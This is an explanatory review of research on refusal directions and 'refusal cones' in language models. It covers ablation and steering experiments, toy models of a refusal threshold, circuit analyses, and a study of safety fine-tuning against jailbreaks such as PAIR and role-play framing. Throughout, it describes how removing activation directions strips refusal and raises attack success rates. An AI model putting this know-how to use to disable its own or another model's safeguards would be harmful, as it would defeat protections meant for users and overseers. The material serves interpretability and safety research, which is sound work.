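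With a cut-off of 60%, Qwen 2.5 3B would have a five-dimensional cone but no two-dimensional one. That would be impossible if every direction in the five-dimensional cone worked, because any two of its basis vectors form a two-dimensional cone inside it. The rates are averages, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the most likely explanation is that the search missed a better two-dimensional cone. It also seems to have missed a better four-dimensional cone in Qwen 2.5 14B, where the one it found did worse than the five-dimensional cone.

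The sampling in this study was also more favourable to the cones. Yu and colleagues drew coefficients from a uniform distribution and then rescaled the resulting vector. If they drew each coefficient independently, as seems likely, this favours the middle of the cone. In two dimensions, it would put 27% of the samples within 15° of an edge, compared with 33% under uniform sampling by angle. The averages in the table may therefore somewhat overstate how well the cones perform.

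Yu and colleagues also compared the basis vectors with the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, the first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, and the others had cosines of less than a hundred-millionth. They took this as a sign that the difference in means captures just one facet of truth. But even two random directions would typically have a far larger cosine, so values this close to zero probably come from how the search built the basis, and they are weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

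### Why larger models might have larger cones

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have higher-dimensional refusal cones because a wider residual stream leaves room for more orthogonal directions that mediate refusal. In the paper, they write only that larger models "appear to support" such cones, but on the project page at the Technical University of Munich, they conclude that larger models exhibit higher cone dimension.

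Width alone is not a very convincing explanation. Even the smallest model has room for 1,536 orthogonal directions, about 300 times as many as a five-dimensional cone needs. Most of them must be useless for controlling refusal, and adding dimensions does not by itself make more of them useful. In the simple model with a single vector w, for instance, the same five edges would each remove 20% of the refusal signal whether the residual stream had 1,536 dimensions or 5,120.

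Capability could matter instead. A more capable model might represent the reasons for refusing in more detail, or pass the same information along in several ways, so that more directions affect whether it refuses. But width and capability increase together across the Qwen 2.5 family, so comparing its four sizes cannot separate their effects. Comparing checkpoints from a single model's training would be more informative, because width stays the same while capability changes.

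A cone may also be easier to find in a larger model than in a smaller one, even if both contain one. A five-dimensional basis consists of 7,680 numbers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 25,600 in Qwen 2.5 14B, so gradient descent has more ways to satisfy the losses in the larger model. The uneven results for Qwen 2.5 3B in the truth study show that the search can go wrong in a small model, although the dip for the 14B model suggests that it can also go wrong in a larger one.

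In the truth study, all five models had a switching rate of at least 98.6% in one dimension, so a lower starting point cannot explain why the rate fell in the two smallest as dimensions were added. Badly written answers cannot explain it either, since the models could only answer yes or no. A real difference between small and large models is therefore more likely, at least for truth. But the results show no sign that the benefit keeps growing with size, as the 7B model did at least as well as the 14B model at every dimension.

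### Limits of sampling and of failed searches

Even if all 256 sampled directions worked, a cone could still contain directions that do not. For 256 successes and no failures, the usual 95% confidence bound is that fewer than about 1.2% of its directions fail. For the 64 samples in the truth study, the same bound is about 4.6%.

The failures are also likely to be where samples are rare. In two dimensions, 44% of a cone lies within 20° of an edge, but in five dimensions less than 3% does, which is about seven samples out of 256. Only 0.17% of a five-dimensional cone lies within 10° of an edge, so there is a 64% chance that no sample lands there. Testing the basis vectors directly, as the group did when choosing a basis, covers the edges. Because a small change in direction should usually have a small effect, good results at the edges and throughout the interior make a large region of failures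 less likely. Together, these checks can strongly suggest that nearly every direction in a cone works, but they cannot prove that all of them do.

A successful search gives a lower bound on the size of the largest cone, but a failed search doesn't give an upper bound, because gradient descent may have missed a better solution. The shared target texts also impose limits, and each run adds directions at only one layer, so a larger cone might exist at another layer.

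Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that other regions that mediate refusal may remain undiscovered. They are less cautious in explaining the plateau in Gemma 2 2B, where they treat the search's failure to find another useful basis vector as evidence that the model has no larger cone. The failure is some evidence for that, particularly because the same search did better on other models, but repeated runs from different starting points would strengthen the evidence. When the group trained single directions with an added independence requirement, the results varied so much between runs that they trained several candidates and kept the best.

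Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment when they searched using movie reviews, although earlier research had found a single direction for whether a text is positive or negative. Sentiment may have a narrower set of working directions than truth or refusal, or the search may have needed different data or targets. Either way, the result suggests that the method does not produce a convincing cone for every concept that has a direction.

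### Studies from 2026 that use refusal cones

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) later took the refusal cone as given in *RefusalGuard* and used it to protect refusal during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new task. They extracted a cone from the original model at each layer they planned to edit, then penalized changes to the activations within the subspace spanned by the cone's basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR after fine-tuning was 41% without the penalty, 12% with a moderate penalty and 7% with the strongest penalty tested. The strongest penalty also lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 0.781 to 0.749.

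This is good evidence that the subspace contains something that matters for refusal. But it does not replicate the cone result, because the penalty treats positive and negative coefficients alike and would work the same way even if many directions in the cone did not mediate refusal. Winninger reran the cone search on four Qwen models, but ablated all the basis vectors together instead of testing sampled directions one at a time. This measures the effect of removing the whole subspace, but does not test whether each direction in the cone works alone.

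## Whether many working directions mean many mechanisms

A model with a refusal cone could still determine whether to refuse in a single step, even though the cone contains infinitely many directions. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They found directions that hardly affect one another. Each direction suppresses refusal, and together they suppress more of it. A model with a single refusal step could also produce all three results. Other experiments distinguish better between one mechanism and several, and most of them suggest that different directions feed into shared later stages.

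### Orthogonal directions can interact

Ablating one direction can change an activation's component along an orthogonal direction in a later layer. Suppose an activation is (3, 0) and the next layer copies the first number into the second, which gives (3, 3). Ablating (1, 0) before that layer turns the activation into (0, 0), so the layer copies a 0 and the component along (0, 1) is 0 instead of 3.

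Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction between refusal directions. They optimized a direction under the constraint that it be orthogonal to the difference in means. They then ablated one of the two directions while the model processed 128 harmful prompts, and measured the cosine similarity between the other direction and the last token's activation at every layer. Ablating the optimized direction weakened the difference in means in the later layers, and ablating the difference in means weakened the optimized direction. This suggests that the model mixes the two as it computes, because if one simply fed the other, only one of the ablations would have had this effect.

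### Independent refusal directions

The group therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ have it if, at every layer examined,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x after ablating μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x after ablating λ, μ)

where x is the activation. In other words, ablating either direction leaves the other's expression unchanged, including any effects that build up over several layers.

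To find such directions, they added a fourth term to the loss, the squared change in these two cosines averaged over the layers. The penalty keeps the changes small but does not force them to zero, and it covers only the last token of harmful prompts. Two directions could still interact at earlier tokens, so the paper's claim that independence rules out every kind of interaction is too strong.

With this term, the search found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that controlled refusal and was nearly independent of the difference in means. The group then searched for more directions, each independent of the difference in means and of all the earlier ones. They found several that suppressed refusal far better than random vectors did, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell as the search went on. Even the first reached only about 36%, while the difference in means reached at least 53% in every model.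 The fall could mean that a model has few independent directions, or that each added constraint makes the search harder. Ordinary inputs can also affect the first independent direction, since the text of a prompt can reduce how strongly it is expressed.

The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from ablating the independent directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each added direction, exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction once there were four, and then levelled off. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than a single mechanism.

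### A toy model with a single decision

Many working directions don't necessarily mean many mechanisms, as a toy example shows. Suppose a model reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, from its activation and refuses when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.4. Harmful prompts sit at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0).

Take any unit vector (a, b) between the two axes, so that neither number is negative. The harmful activation has a component of a + b along it. Ablating the vector lowers the sum by (a + b)² and leaves

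2 − (a + b)² = 1 − 2ab

Ablating the vector from a harmful prompt leaves a sum that ranges from 0 for the diagonal direction to 1 for either axis. This is always below the threshold, so the model complies. Adding three units of the vector to a harmless prompt gives a sum of 3(a + b), which is at least 3, so the model refuses. Every direction between the axes therefore mediates refusal, and the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though it only compares one sum with a threshold.

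The axes also behave like the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating either axis leaves the value on the other unchanged. In a real model, thousands of other numbers would keep the activation's length almost constant, so the cosines would hardly change either. Ablating both axes also does more than ablating one. A more strongly harmful prompt at (1.5, 1.5) still has a sum of 1.5 after one ablation, so the model refuses it, but the second ablation reduces the sum to 0. The second ablation would therefore raise the ASR over a mixture of mild and severe prompts.

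The example needs a third input to reproduce the finding that a direction can work while being independent of the difference in means. With two inputs, the difference in means is (1, 1), and the only direction orthogonal to it, (1, −1), has no effect on the sum. Suppose a third input equals 1 on every prompt and the threshold is 2.4. The difference in means is now (1, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to the third axis. Ablating the third axis lowers the harmful sum from 3 to 2, so the model complies. Adding three units along that axis to a harmless prompt gives a sum of 4, so the model refuses. The third input therefore controls refusal independently of the difference in means, even though it carries no information about whether a prompt is harmful.

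This could happen in a real model too. If a direction is orthogonal to the difference in means, harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along it at the layer and position where the averages were taken. Ablating it there removes the same amount from both groups on average, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues tested independence only on harmful prompts, so their test can't show whether the directions help the model tell the two groups apart.

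The toy model also suggests that the refusal threshold limits the size of a cone. Suppose there are n equal inputs and the threshold is 70% of their total. Ablating one input leaves (n − 1)/n of the sum, which is 50% for two inputs and 67% for three, but 75% for four, so the model still refuses and the cone stops at three dimensions. Adding more inputs would not make the cone larger, because each edge has to remove at least 30% of the sum, and the shares removed by orthogonal edges can total at most 100%. A cone of five dimensions, the largest the search reported, would need a threshold of at least 80%.

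In this model, the dimension of the cone measures how narrowly harmful prompts exceed the threshold, not how many mechanisms there are. The higher-dimensional cones in larger models could then mean that those models refuse by a smaller margin, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### One sum or separate triggers

Now suppose the model refuses when either input exceeds 0.7. This rule represents two mechanisms better, because each can cause a refusal without the other. The table compares the rules for the same harmful prompts at (1, 1) and harmless prompts at (0, 0).

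| Intervention | Refuses if x₁ + x₂ > 1.4 | Refuses if x₁ > 0.7 or x₂ > 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate x₁ on a harmful prompt | Complies | Refuses |
| Ablate x₁ and x₂ together | Complies | Complies |
| Ablate the diagonal direction | Complies | Complies |
| Add 3 units of x₁ to a harmless prompt | Refuses | Refuses |
| Add 1 unit of x₁ to a harmless prompt | Complies | Refuses |

Only the first and last rows distinguish the rules. The third row shows that suppressing refusal with one direction is weak evidence that refusal has only one mechanism, since the diagonal direction removes both triggers at once.

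The first row counts against separate triggers in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the difference in means hardly changed the independent direction but still raised the ASR to 79%. If the independent direction could trigger refusal by itself at its normal strength, the model should still have refused most of the requests it refused before. A sum fits this result better, because the independent direction can contribute to refusal without being enough to cause it.

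The last row is harder to check because most studies add a direction at a strength chosen to produce refusals. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used more natural strengths in Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of learned features, most of them inactive at any one time. When they set 250 harm-related features to their average level on harmful prompts, the model refused only 8 of 50 harmless questions. Random features caused no refusals in 150 trials, so the effect is probably real, but the harm-related features were rarely enough to cause a refusal at that level. The 250 features may also not include all the ones that matter.

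### Refusals that outlast an ablation

Some models keep refusing after an ablation, as the rule with separate triggers predicts. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to remove refusal from four models with one direction each. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo 3 7B, but it fell only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. In OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the best direction that left the text coherent reversed 4% of refusals.

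These failures could come from a second trigger or from the intervention itself. Reblitz-Richardson edited only one layer, so later layers may have restored the signal. Wang and colleagues found that one direction worked nearly as well as larger sets in the same Llama model. The ablation method also matters. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the OLMo direction in a different way, 17 of 100 harmful requests went from refusal to compliance, but 33 went from compliance to refusal. A surviving refusal is therefore weak evidence for a second mechanism unless other ways of ablating the direction also fail to remove it.

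Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model normally refused all 100 of their harmful requests. When they steered it away from refusal, it complied with 39 if they kept its original reasoning, 70 if they removed the reasoning, and 94 if they let it write new reasoning while steered. With that new reasoning but no steering, it complied with 48.

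Changing only the activations or only the written reasoning accounts for at most 39 + 48 = 87 requests, so at least 7 of the 94 gave way only when both changed. For those requests, either the activations or the reasoning was enough to sustain the refusal. A single sum could behave the same way on requests that clear the threshold by a wide margin, as the prompt at (1.5, 1.5) does in the toy model. But the model reads its reasoning back as text, so the reasoning is a physically separate route to refusal, whatever rule combines the two. This separate route could also help explain why GPT-OSS-20B resisted single directions.

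A refusal can have many contributing components without having many triggers. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, contributed to the refusal decision. The largest contributor supplied 11.7% of the total, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Even so, ablating a single direction removed refusal. These heads jointly write a signal that ablating one direction can remove. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern a refusal cone, but a cone consists of many directions that each work alone.

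### Where the directions meet

If different directions act through one mechanism, their effects should pass through the same parts of the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this with three kinds of steering vector in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first was the difference in means, the second was trained to make refusals or compliant answers more likely, and the third was trained to favour one kind of response over the other. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

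For each vector, the group looked for a circuit, a subset of the connections between the model's components that carries the effect of steering. They compared steered and unsteered runs and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the output. To check a circuit, they let the steered values pass through its connections and held all the others at their unsteered values. The measure of success was

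faithfulness = (effect through the circuit − effect without steering) / (full effect − effect without steering)

In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 with the difference-in-means vector. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90%. They could have shared locations by coincidence, so the group also steered with each vector through the circuits found for the other two. Those circuits recovered most of the effect, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

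They also found that the steering vectors mostly change what information attention heads copy from earlier positions, rather than how much the heads draw from each position. A head computes these two things separately. Holding the amounts drawn at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by about 9% on average across three models, while holding the copied information fixed reduced it by 64%.

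This is the best available evidence that different refusal directions share a later pathway, but it has limits. All three vectors acted at the same layer, and their cosine similarities are far above chance, so the component they share may produce much of their effect. The method also treats each multilayer perceptron (MLP) as a single unit, so two separate computations inside one MLP would look like a shared circuit. Cheng and colleagues studied steering, which can't reveal a backup mechanism that takes over only after an ablation.

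Khindkar and Povarova looked for separate circuits by comparing how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. Before ablation, the model refused every prompt of both kinds. Ablating features tied to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating features tied to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Each kind of refusal thus depends on some features that the other does not, although the test sets had only 10 to 20 prompts each.

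The model could have two complete refusal circuits, or two detectors that feed a shared refusal stage. Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablations at layers 9, 20 and 31 and scored compliance from 0 to 5. Ablating the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Ablating the features for questions about the model had an effect of 0.35 at layer 9 and 0.20 at the later two layers. Khindkar and Povarova favour two circuits because the effects appear at different depths.

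Their results seem to fit a shared stage at least as well as separate circuits. Two detectors could form at different depths and still feed the same later stage. At layer 31, ablating the harm features also raised compliance with the questions about the model by 0.65, which we would expect from a shared stage but not from separate circuits. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that this layer handles the language of refusal, not the type of content, which is close to describing a shared stage. But the 95% interval for the 0.65 runs from 0.05 to 1.35, so neither explanation has strong support.

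A shared stage would also have to receive more than a single number. When the harm features made the model refuse to explain how to learn Spanish, the model said that language learning was potentially dangerous. When the other set of features made it refuse, it said that it was a language model and could not personally learn. If the later layers responded only to whether a sum passed a threshold, the refusals should have sounded alike. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares more kinds of refusal and finds that their directions have much the same effect on whether a model refuses.

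Two directions can also belong to successive steps of one process. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that adding either their harmfulness direction or their refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the expected answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so the model treated the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

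The design separates harmfulness from refusal because the two should produce opposite answers. "No" is the answer for a harmless request, but it also resembles a refusal. A direction that made the request seem harmful should produce "Certainly", while one that only made the model more inclined to refuse should produce "No". The two directions are therefore more likely to be an assessment of harm and a response to it than two competing mechanisms.

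### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

Other behaviours besides refusal also have many working directions. In 2024 a researcher started with a vector that made Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a small chat model, answer in Python code when added at layer 8, then searched for other vectors that led to similar activations at layer 16. Each new vector had to be orthogonal to all those before it. About 800 of them still made the model write code. Similar searches worked for vectors that made it write science problems or speak as an alien species.

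A small model seems unlikely to have 800 separate mechanisms for writing code. Each vector may instead overlap slightly with a single code direction. The overlap would have to be tiny, because 800 orthogonal vectors cannot all have a cosine above 0.035 with the same direction. For comparison, random vectors in this model's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.022. The vectors would then have to be longer to make up for the small overlap. The new vectors were about three times as long as the original, and those the researcher shortened to its length stopped working.

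Another explanation is that the layers in between may turn orthogonal changes at layer 8 into nearly the same change at layer 16, which is what the search rewarded. Activations at layer 16 pointed in similar directions under most of the vectors, and much less so under random ones. This is an extreme case of many directions leading to one later state. The comparison with refusal cones is imperfect because the researcher added these vectors but did not ablate them.

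### What outputs can reveal about a direction

Some researchers draw a more general conclusion, that a model's behaviour can't show which direction it uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call a steering vector identifiable if no vector in another direction gives the same outputs on all prompts and at all strengths. For a small steering strength α, the outputs change by approximately

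change in output = α J v

where v is the steering vector and J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that lists how much each output responds to each number in the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the outputs, then J v₀ = 0 and J (v + v₀) = J v. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives another vector with the same effect, so there are infinitely many.

In the first toy model, for example, the output depends only on x₁ + x₂, so J is (1, 1) and v₀ can be (1, −1). Adding either (1, 1) or (2, 0) to an activation raises the sum by 2, so no one could tell from the output which vector was added. Ablation does distinguish the two directions, because on a harmful prompt ablating the first leaves a sum of 0 and ablating the second leaves 1.

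The argument is sound if such a v₀ exists, but a real model may not have one, because J changes from prompt to prompt and v₀ would have to have no effect for any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B are inert, but they measure how little the activations vary along those dimensions. They acknowledge that they have not shown this to be the same as how little the dimensions affect the outputs.

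Their experiments are less convincing than the theory. They steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding a random vector orthogonal to the steering vector changed the scores by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average, which they count as negligible. But the random vector had a length of only 1, which may be short compared with the steering vector. They also tested random vectors as long as the steering vector and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the random vector shifted the predictions by 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so the outputs were clearly not identical, even if the classifiers did not detect the difference.

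Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the orthogonal vector changed the predictions less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. In the Qwen model, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. However, replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding a vector of that length does. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction, so the Qwen ratios are no evidence of inert dimensions. The ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat better evidence.

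In another comparison, the difference in means and the first principal component had cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 but similar trait scores. For sentiment in the Llama model, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. Their scores could be similar because both vectors work, or because neither changes sentiment much.

A direction that changes whether a model refuses need not be the one the model normally uses, and finding more such directions doesn't solve this problem. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains that if a method recovers only mixtures of the underlying concepts, each steering vector it learns may change all of them at once. Separating the concepts takes pairs of examples that differ in one concept at a time. The harmful and harmless prompts in most refusal studies are not paired this way.

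## One dominant direction and several secondary ones in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the same prompts before and after the model was trained to refuse jailbreaks, rather than contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. It ranks directions by how much of the change in activations they account for. The paper describes one dominant direction that governs refusal and several secondary ones that respond to cues such as role-play or hypothetical framing. Unlike the directions in a refusal cone, the secondary ones need not control refusal on their own.

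### Training the model against jailbreaks

The group started from the Instruct version of the model, which already refused most plainly harmful requests but complied with many jailbreak prompts. The training set had 1,300 harmful prompts, some disguised with jailbreak methods, and 1,300 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. They tried two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce a given output for each prompt. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour one of two responses, which in this case meant refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

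Fine-tuning cut the average StrongREJECT score across jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 and raised the model's refusal accuracy to 90%. The paper's detailed results suggest a lower starting score, since eight jailbreak methods average about 0.38 before training. Two of those methods scored below 0.1 because the model could not interpret their scrambled text. The training clearly worked on these kinds of jailbreak from either starting score.

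Supervised training worked faster than DPO. One of the jailbreaks, PAIR, uses a second model to keep rewriting a request until the target model answers it. With 10 examples of each jailbreak in the training set, supervised training lowered the score for PAIR from 0.74 to 0.14, while DPO lowered it to 0.42.

The main text says the supervised model learned to write refusals, but an appendix describes training it to label each prompt "safe" or "unsafe". If the appendix is right, the model's dominant direction may represent a judgement that a request is harmful, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. A single direction could also be largely sufficient for sorting prompts under two labels.

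### From a change in activations to a ranked list

For each prompt and layer, the group recorded the activation at the start of the response before training (x) and after it (x′). They then fitted the linear map that best predicts the new activations from the old ones:

x′ ≈ Wx + b

W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If training had changed nothing, W would equal the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, and b would be zero. W − I therefore captures the part of the change that depends on the prompt. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple steps:

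(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each step multiplies the old activation's component along v by a strength σ (the singular value) and adds that multiple of u. The v vectors are orthogonal to one another, as are the u vectors, and the steps are ordered from largest σ to smallest. Pan and colleagues use the v vectors as their directions, with the first as the dominant direction at that layer and the others as secondary.

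Suppose training turns every activation (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂ + 3x₁). The decomposition then has one step, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 3. The change depends on the first number but appears in the second. Ranked directions such as v therefore describe what the change depends on, which may differ from where it appears. Ablating v from the new activation would leave the added 3x₁ in place, so we need experiments to tell whether removing a ranked direction undoes what the model learned.

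The ranking also leaves out b, the part of the change that is the same for every prompt. If training made the model more cautious by adding one fixed vector to all its activations, no ranked direction would reflect it.

The 2,600 prompts are also too few to determine the map. Each number in the new activation depends on 4,096 weights and an offset, and each prompt gives only one equation for them. Many different maps would therefore fit the data perfectly, and the ranking depends on which one the fitting procedure returns.

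### How many directions changed at each layer

To count the directions that matter, the group calculated an effective rank, the smallest number r for which

(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (sum of all σ²) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. Take singular values of 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 50, so the first direction accounts for 72% of the total, the first two for 90% and the first three for 98%. The effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 70%, 2 at 90% and 3 at 95%.

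In slides about the study, Pan and colleagues explain that they chose a threshold of 70% to focus on fewer than 10 directions, so the small number is partly a result of that choice. They describe the ratio as the share of variance in the change that the directions explain. This description is exact only if the old activations vary equally along every direction, but in practice they vary much more along some directions than others.

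With supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first 10 of the model's 32 layers, at every threshold the group tried. It then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. The group interprets the rank of 1 in the early layers as a sign that safety training neither adds nor strengthens directions there. But the effective rank measures how concentrated a change is, and it is at least 1 whenever anything has changed, so a rank of 1 is compatible with either almost no change or a large change along one direction.

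To explain the last layer, the group suggests that DPO's pairs of responses led to more varied outputs. The safe and unsafe labels would be a simpler explanation, because a model choosing between two words needs only one distinction by the last layer, while a model that writes refusals and answers can begin them in many ways.

Other evidence suggests that the training method affects how a model represents refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with each of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, and a preference method similar to DPO. In every model, each method produced a difference-in-means direction that differed from the original and from those of the other two methods. The preference method used a different number of prompts, so the data may explain part of its effect.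 The study compared single directions and did not measure how many refusal directions each model had. The content of the training data can also change that number.

### How well the dominant direction predicts refusal

The group tested whether the component along the dominant direction distinguished refusals from other responses. It separated them well from about layer 18. A direction computed by contrasting prompts, which they call a probe vector, was already accurate at layer 3. In the slides, the dominant direction was right 94% of the time on StrongREJECT's requests, compared with 76% to 79% for the probe vector, depending on which of two versions they used. On PAIR prompts, the dominant direction was slightly less accurate than the probe vector, at 88% compared with 90% or 91%.

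Pan and colleagues emphasise that they found the dominant direction without supervision, because the decomposition uses no labels. But the fine-tuning did use labels or example responses, so training still supplied information about which prompts were harmful. Even so, the decomposition was not set up to look for refusal, and it found a direction that predicts refusal. This is good evidence that much of what the model learned lies along that direction.

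The dominant direction also seems to settle at a certain depth. In the early layers, each direction comes from several directions in the previous layer. In later layers, each comes mostly from its counterpart in the previous layer. For example, the dominant direction at layer 20 comes largely from the one at layer 19. After layer 15, prediction accuracy levels off, but the probability assigned to the right outcome keeps growing. The later layers appear to strengthen a decision that is mostly formed by then.

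### Tracing directions to words

A decomposition doesn't label the directions it finds, so the group adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what drives each one. They started with a score, the squared component of an activation along a direction. They divided this score among the numbers that fed into it, then divided each number's share among its own inputs, and continued back to the words of the prompt. The shares at each layer add up to the original score.

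An input's relevance is negative when its contribution has the opposite sign to the overall component. Suppose one input contributes 3 to the component along a direction and another contributes −1. The component is 2 and its square is 4. The first input supplied 3/2 of the component, so its relevance is 3/2 of 4, which is 6. The second input's relevance is −2, and the two still add up to 4.

The same method can trace a direction back to directions in an earlier layer. The table shows the words most relevant to each of five directions, and each direction's relevance to the dominant one at layer 25.

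| Direction | Most relevant words | Relevance to the dominant direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, first | "divisive", "ideologies", "PT", "not" | 0.517 |
| Layer 14, second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Layer 14, fifth | "Chat", "G", "PT" | 0.094 |
| Layer 14, sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |
| Layer 15, first | "PT", "divisive", "ideologies", "safety" | 0.582 |

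The first direction at layer 14 responds mainly to harmful subject matter and contributes by far the most to the later dominant direction. The second responds to hypothetical framing and has about a fifth as much influence as the first. Its relevance is negative, so it works against the later dominant direction, which Pan and colleagues interpret as making refusal less likely. The fifth responds to "ChatGPT", which the tokenizer splits into "Chat", "G" and "PT". It makes a small positive contribution, probably because role-play jailbreaks often mention ChatGPT and the model learned to refuse them.

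The signs for hypothetical framing are slightly puzzling because "Imagine" is among the top words for both the second direction, which weakens the later dominant direction, and the sixth, which strengthens it. The model may have kept an older tendency to refuse less when a request is hypothetical, while learning to refuse when "Imagine" appears with a demand for a cheerful reply. The averages could also mislead, because they cover all the training prompts, half of which were harmless. On a harmless prompt, the overall result may point towards compliance, so an input with negative relevance could push towards refusal.

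The labels rest partly on a single prompt. The group wrote it by hand and included typical jailbreak features, such as a ChatGPT-like persona, a fictional study, a divisive topic and a demand for an agreeable opening. Only words in that prompt could rank high for any direction. If the second direction responded to academic language or to long instructions in general, this prompt might not have shown it. The fragment "PT" also ranks high for the first direction at both layers, so even the dominant direction responds to more than harmful subject matter.

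The paper compares these results with the logit lens, a method that translates a direction directly into the model's vocabulary. For the second direction, the logit lens gave "safety", "help", "happy" and "divisive", which don't suggest hypothetical framing. Pan and colleagues consider relevance propagation more faithful. The words from relevance propagation do make more sense together, but that is a judgement, since nobody knows the right answer.

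### Removing directions from the trained model

The sixth direction has the strongest support because the group also tested it with an intervention. The words associated with it resembled the phrasing of PAIR jailbreaks, so the group removed the direction while the supervised model generated responses. The model could no longer refuse PAIR prompts but still refused the other kinds of jailbreak. When the group instead removed the dominant direction at layer 25, the model stopped refusing altogether.

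General damage to the model is unlikely to have affected only one family of jailbreaks. The group also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on responses to ordinary instructions. It was 6.59 for the supervised model, 7.32 without the sixth direction and 7.04 without the dominant one. The original Llama model scored 7.10, so neither removal did much harm by this measure. The sixth direction's average relevance was only 0.086, which shows that a small average can hide a large effect on a few prompts. The labels for the second and fifth directions lack a similar test.

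In another experiment, the group removed most of the secondary directions together, but kept any whose correlation with harmfulness was above 0.7 to preserve refusals of plainly harmful requests. Refusals of jailbreaks fell, which suggests that the secondary directions matter jointly. But a direction with a correlation of 0.69 would share almost half its variance with harmfulness, so this test does not cleanly separate jailbreak cues from harm.

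The effect on the dominant direction is also hard to explain. Removing the secondary directions pushed harmful prompts further away from harmless ones along the dominant direction. If the component along that direction determined refusal, the model should have refused more. Pan and colleagues also link refusal to a higher value along the dominant direction in one place and a lower value in another. This inconsistency doesn't affect the relevance scores, because squaring a component discards its sign, but it leaves the mechanism uncertain.

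One possible cause is the intervention itself. The paper describes it as removing a direction, but the formula subtracts a chosen multiple of the direction, which is steering rather than directional ablation. Subtracting too much could move an activation outside its normal range, where a model may stop refusing for other reasons.

The group also found that the fine-tuned model was less likely to refuse harmful prompts that lacked the familiar jailbreak cues, which suggests it had partly learned to respond to the cues instead of the harm.

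Many of the harmful prompts in the training data were disguised with jailbreak framing, while the harmless ones were taken unchanged from OR-Bench. The model could therefore lower its training loss by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. The secondary directions may reflect this imbalance more than any general way in which models represent role-play.

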